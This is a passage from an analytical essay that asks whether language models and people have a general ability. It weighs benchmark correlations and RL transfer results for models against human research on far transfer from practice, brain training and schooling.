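Across many models, however, scores on different tests tend to rise together. This makes it reasonable for Epoch AI to combine them into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), written for Epoch, Greg Burnham found that the largest difference between models was that some did better than others at nearly everything. The next largest was that some models, typically Claude models, were good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics.

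This resembles the *g* factor in people, but it doesn't establish that models have something like general intelligence in varying amounts, because a shared factor can have other causes. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. For models, computing power could play the same role as age.

Suppose that scores on a coding test and a history test each have a correlation of 0.8 with the computing power used in training. If the two have nothing else in common, they will still correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. To find out whether they share anything more, we can calculate the correlation that remains once computing power has been taken into account:

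$$r_{12 \cdot C} = \frac{r_{12} - r_{1C}\, r_{2C}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{1C}^2)(1 - r_{2C}^2)}}$$

Here *r*₁₂ is the correlation between the two tests, and the other two are each test's correlation with computing power, *C*. If the tests correlate at 0.7 with each other and at 0.8 with computing power, their correlation after controlling for computing power is (0.7 − 0.64)/0.36, or about 0.17.

Xi and colleagues found that, before RL, the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 beat the 3-billion-weight version in all five environments. Anyone who calculated correlations from models like these would find a strong general factor that mostly reflected size.

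Developers' priorities could have the same effect. Companies try to improve their models at coding, mathematics and answering questions at once, so a newer model is usually better at all three, even if each improvement came from separate work. Comparing an old model with a new one is therefore a bit like comparing a guppy with a chimpanzee. The difference may be large and consistent, but it has too many possible causes to show that a single ability caused it.

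Gwern could reply that the scaling hypothesis predicts this. If more computing power makes a model better at everything, including things nobody trained it to do, it hardly matters whether we call the shared factor computing power or intelligence. That is a good reply about forecasting, but it leaves open whether the extra computing power gives the model one ability that many tasks use, or just room for more separate skills. Tasks unlike any in the training data would reveal the difference, because separate skills would be of little use there.

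Epoch's index is also limited as a guide to how well models do real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch tested six models on tasks from its own staff's jobs. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Breeding experiments were better evidence about general intelligence in animals than correlations were, because researchers could select for one kind of learning and see whether others improved. Researchers can do the same kind of experiment on a language model with RL. When Xi and colleagues trained their larger model in one environment, its average gain in other environments was about a twelfth of its gain in that one, which suggests that most of what it learned was specific to that environment. Repeating this with a frontier model, whose pretraining gives it far more to build on,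 would be much better evidence about general ability than another correlation between benchmarks.

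## Whether practice and schooling make people more able in general

Psychologists ran this kind of experiment on people long before anyone could run it on a neural network. They tested several abilities, had people practise one, and then retested every ability.

Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, questioned the idea that school exercises improve pupils' general powers of attention. They had five people practise marking every word in a book that contained both an *e* and an *s*. Before and after this practice, the five people marked words containing other pairs of letters, misspelled words, and the letter A on a sheet of random capitals. They got much better at the practised task but improved less at the others. Their accuracy rose most for words with *s* and *p* or with *e* and *r*, which each share a letter with the practised pair. On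 pages with a different layout, accuracy fell even for *e* and *r*.

Some of the gains in speed may have come from taking a test twice. Eight people who did not practice in between also finished 5 to 14% sooner the second time, though they missed more words.

Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task helps with another only where the two share "identical elements", such as a letter to look for or a habit of moving the eyes. Their experiments were rough, but the idea has lasted. It would explain why practice with spatulas helped a robot pick up knives, and why Sutskever expected 10,000 hours of competitive programming to help a student so little in a later career.

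They also noticed that their method measured how well people did at a new task, but not how quickly people could then learn it. The same method would have understated the advantage of the simulated agent Newt, whose lead over an untrained agent roughly doubled once both had practised the new tasks.

### Six weeks of brain games

In 2010 Adrian Owen and colleagues tested broad training more directly, with 11,430 volunteers who trained online for six weeks. One group played games that required reasoning and planning. A second played a wider mix, including memory, attention and arithmetic games. A third group looked up the answers to obscure questions. Everyone was supposed to train for at least ten minutes a day, three days a week.

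People got better at the games they played, but on separate tests of reasoning and memory, neither training group improved noticeably more than the people who looked up trivia. The group with the wider mixture could remember 0.03 more digits than before, compared with 0.2 more for the trivia group. Greater variety therefore brought no visible benefit, although the minimum training was only three hours in total.

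Companies were already selling such games to millions of people, and scientists publicly disagreed about whether they worked. In October 2014 more than 70 researchers signed an open letter saying there was no compelling evidence that brain games reduce or reverse cognitive decline. Two months later, 133 scientists and therapists signed another, saying that some kinds of training brought benefits in everyday life.

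Simons, Boot and colleagues (2016), in *Do “Brain-Training” Programs Work?*, tried to settle the dispute by checking the published trials that leading companies cited on their websites. They found extensive evidence that training improves the tasks people practise, less evidence that it improves closely related tasks, and little evidence that it improves distant ones or daily life. None of the trials met all of the reviewers' standards for good design. The companies had presumably picked their best evidence, which makes these findings more damaging to their claims.

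Longer training hasn't clearly helped. *Practice makes perfect, but to what end?* describes a trial in which 103 healthy older adults used either a brain-training app or an alternative programme for three months. The app's users improved at every task they practised, but they didn't improve more than the other group on any separate test. In *A Large-Scale, Cross-Sectional Investigation Into the Efficacy of Brain Training*, Hampshire, Sandrone and Hellyer (2019) used surveys of 60,222 people and found that those who said they did brain training had no advantage over those who didn't. This evidence is weaker because people worried about their memory may be more likely to take up brain training.

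### What the comparison group does

Chess masters and expert musicians are more intelligent than average, so it is tempting to think that chess and music lessons would make children cleverer. But clever children may just be more likely to take up chess and stick with it. Trials avoid this problem by comparing a trained group with a control group. The effect is the extra improvement in the trained group, divided by how much people's scores normally vary:

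$$d = \frac{\text{gain of trained group} - \text{gain of control group}}{\text{standard deviation of scores}}$$

IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 points, so an effect of 0.2 is like gaining 3 points.

What the control group does matters a great deal. A *passive* control group carries on as usual, while an *active* one gets some other engaging activity. People who know they are having special training may try harder on the final test, and only an active control group can reveal this. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017), a review of chess, music and working-memory training, the better-designed studies found smaller effects. (Working memory is what people use to hold and work with information for a few seconds, as when adding two numbers in their head.)

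Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, later brought together results from 332 samples with almost 22,000 people. These are some of their estimates of far transfer:

| Training | Any control group, uncorrected | Active control group, corrected for publication bias |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory, children | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Working memory, adults | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Music, children | 0.19 | −0.02 |
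| Chess, children | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Action video games, adults | 0.08 | −0.01 |

Publication bias arises when journals publish successful trials more readily than failed ones. The last column changes two things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the apparent benefit came from each. The chess figure in that column also comes from only three samples. But the estimates are all very close to zero, and the differences between kinds of training were no larger than expected by chance. Near transfer still appeared in the stricter comparison.

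These results are evidence against the idea that any demanding mental activity strengthens a general ability. They are less informative about broad training, because most of the programmes drilled one kind of activity. Gobet and Sala say that too few trials have tested programmes covering several abilities for a proper meta-analysis, though none has produced compelling evidence of far transfer.

### The best results for training

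Interest in working-memory training grew after Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that it raised fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. According to *Commercial Brain Training*, later studies failed to reproduce the effect. Several meta-analyses still found benefits, but according to *Can we enhance working memory?*, Melby-Lervåg and Hulme reanalysed the data from two of them and attributed the positive results to poor methods, including using passive control groups and not adjusting for differences that existed before training.

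A September 2026 meta-analysis suggests that the type of training may matter after all. *The asymmetry of working memory training transfer* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared two types of working memory training in 55 studies of healthy people. In *span* training, people repeat back a list. In *updating* training, they keep revising what they remember, for example by saying whether each letter in a series matches the one two places earlier. Updating training improved performance on tasks outside working memory by 0.12, while span training improved it by 0.008. Fu and colleagues think practising a more demanding task prepares people for less demanding ones, but not the other way round.

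This would fit the view that general ability comes from hard tasks, but the evidence is weak. The difference between the two types could be due to chance, and Fu and colleagues required studies to have a control group but not an active one. Their 0.12 equals Gobet and Sala's uncorrected average, which disappeared under stricter conditions.

The strongest positive result comes from a randomised trial in ordinary classrooms, described in *The Impact of Working-Memory Training on Children’s Cognitive and Noncognitive Skills* (Berger, Fehr and colleagues, 2025). Children aged six and seven did working-memory training as part of their normal school day. They improved at geometry, fluid intelligence and resisting impulses as well as at working memory. In an earlier version of the paper, Berger and colleagues reported that the gains beyond working memory became fully visible only after 12 to 13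 months. Three to four years after the training, the trained children were about 16 percentage points more likely to enter the academic track in secondary school.

Luck or extra effort on test day doesn't easily explain a benefit that grows over a year, though some trials will succeed by luck, and the average for children in Gobet and Sala's table is 0.01. We would expect slow growth if the training made children slightly better at learning from their lessons, a possibility Thorndike and Woodworth had left open. Trials that test people soon after training ends would miss this growth. One trial isn't enough to establish this explanation, and not everyone seems to show a delayed benefit. An October 2026 meta-analysis, *Cognitive transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults*, covered people with mild cognitive impairment and found a lasting far-transfer effect of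 0.02, from only five trials.

### A year of school

School is a much bigger and more varied form of practice. People who spend longer in education score higher on intelligence tests, which could be because education raises their scores or because people who already score well stay longer. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined three kinds of study designed to separate these explanations, covering more than 600,000 people.

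The first kind compares people who had similar scores as children but spent different lengths of time in education. It gives a gain of 1.2 IQ points per extra year. Its main weakness is that childhood tests are imprecise. Suppose that people who will go to university average 115 at age 11 and everyone else averages 95. Anna is in the first group, Ben is in the second, and both score 110. Anna probably had a slightly bad day and Ben a good one. If a fifth of the variation within each group is noise, our best guesses for their true levels are

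$$115 - 0.8 \times 5 = 111 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 95 + 0.8 \times 15 = 107$$

We would therefore expect Anna to score four points higher than Ben later even if university taught her nothing. Over four years, that is a point a year, close to the whole estimate. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* raises this objection to the figure for higher education and finds a smaller effect after correcting for the problem.

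The second kind of study uses changes in the law. In the 1960s Norway raised compulsory schooling by two years, but different districts made the change at different times. Researchers could therefore compare young men from districts with and without the change, using the intelligence test that the army gave them. The calculation is simple:

$$\text{gain per year} = \frac{\text{difference in average score}}{\text{difference in average years of schooling}}$$

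If a reform adds half a year to the average pupil's schooling and raises the average score by one point, the estimated effect is two points per year. The Norwegian estimate was 3.7 points per year, and the average across all such studies was 2.1. This method is probably the most trustworthy of the three, because pupils didn't choose when their district changed its rules. But it measures the effect only on pupils who would otherwise have left early, and it assumes the reform affected scores only by keeping pupils in school longer.

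The third kind of study uses children's birthdays. If children must turn six by the end of August to start school, one born on 31 August starts a year before one born on 1 September. Researchers work out how quickly scores rise with age within each school year, extend that trend across the cut-off date, and count any extra jump as the effect of school. The estimated effect is 5.2 points per year of school, but the children were about ten on average when tested, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no studies that checked whether the gain lasted into adulthood. Many of the tests covered things that schools teach, such as arithmetic. The gain was 6.2 points on those tests and 3.8 on the rest.

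Schooling seems to raise test scores, including on things that schools don't directly teach. In the studies of law changes, the gain was about as large on tests of reasoning, memory and speed as on tests that mixed these with knowledge. It was no smaller in older adults than in young ones. *Education Is Positively and Causally Linked With Spatial Navigation Ability* used similar reforms and linked extra schooling to better route-finding in a video game. Nobody knows whether the gains keep adding up, so we can't estimate the effect of twelve years of school by multiplying two points by twelve.

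### General ability or many separate skills

A higher IQ score could reflect an increase in the general factor, *g*, or separate improvements in several skills. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests that school might help people with unfamiliar problems by exercising reasoning and memory more than the alternatives to school would, or just by teaching better strategies and test-taking skills.

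The two explanations make different predictions. If a year of school changes *g* by Δ*g*, the change in a person's score on test *j* should be

$$\Delta x_j = \lambda_j\,\Delta g + s_j$$

where λ is the test's loading on *g* and *s* is any direct effect on that test alone. If the whole effect goes through *g*, every *s* is zero, and a test with a loading of 0.8 should gain twice as much as one with a loading of 0.4.

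Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, tested whether schooling improves general ability (*g*) or only specific skills. They studied 1,091 people in Scotland, most of whom had taken an intelligence test in 1947, at about age 11, and who took ten tests at about 70. The researchers compared three models, in which schooling affected only *g*, both *g* and some tests directly, or only some tests directly. The third model fitted best. In that model, schooling was linked to seven of the ten tests, most strongly to remembering a story, but not to the three tests of holding information in mind, such as repeating digits backwards.

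This is the best evidence that schooling builds separate skills, but it comes from one study, and the other two models also fitted the data well. Pupils weren't randomly assigned to stay at school, so the problem of imprecise childhood tests applies here too. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob couldn't answer the question with their much larger collection of studies, because nearly all of them reported scores on separate tests and didn't estimate *g*.

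The word "specific" can also be misleading, because the seven tests included pattern puzzles and arranging blocks to match a design, which few schools teach. A person who improves at seven such different things has become more intelligent in the first of Chollet's two senses, even if *g* hasn't changed. The tests didn't measure whether the person has also become a faster learner, which is the second sense.

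In a trial in India, Brown, Kaur and colleagues (2025, *Cognitive Endurance as Human Capital*) tested whether 1,600 primary-school pupils could get better at sustained mental effort by practising it. Each kind of practice they tried raised school performance by 0.09 standard deviations, even when the practice had no academic content. They concluded that effortful thinking itself makes children better at learning. Their other evidence suggests that an extra year of school improves mental endurance only in better schools.

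Almost every long task depends on endurance, although endurance isn't reasoning. It is therefore a plausible "identical element" in tasks that otherwise have nothing in common. The effect is small, but it is a real case of practice in one thing helping with many others.

### Seven hours and a thousand hours

The brain-training and schooling results look contradictory, but the amounts of practice are very different. In Fu and colleagues' collection, half of the studies gave people seven hours of training or less. A school year might contain 1,000 hours of lessons. If those lessons raise IQ by two points, seven hours at the same rate would raise it by

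$$2 \times \frac{7}{1{,}000} = 0.014 \text{ points}$$

A simple trial would need roughly 18 million people in each group to have a good chance of detecting such a small gain. The failed trials are therefore strong evidence against companies' promises of quick results, but they would also have failed if varied practice builds general ability slowly, over thousands of hours.

Both groups in a brain-training trial also start with brains that evolved to learn well and years of experience talking, playing, reading and finding their way around. The trial measures only what a few more hours of training add. That is more like giving a pretrained language model RL in one environment than like training a network from random weights, and Xi and colleagues found that most of the gain from such RL stayed in that environment. Weak far transfer in adults is a reason to doubt that a little extra practice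 will make an already capable learner more capable in general. It doesn't show how much breadth such a learner needed in the first place, and it would be unethical to raise children on a single kind of task to find out.
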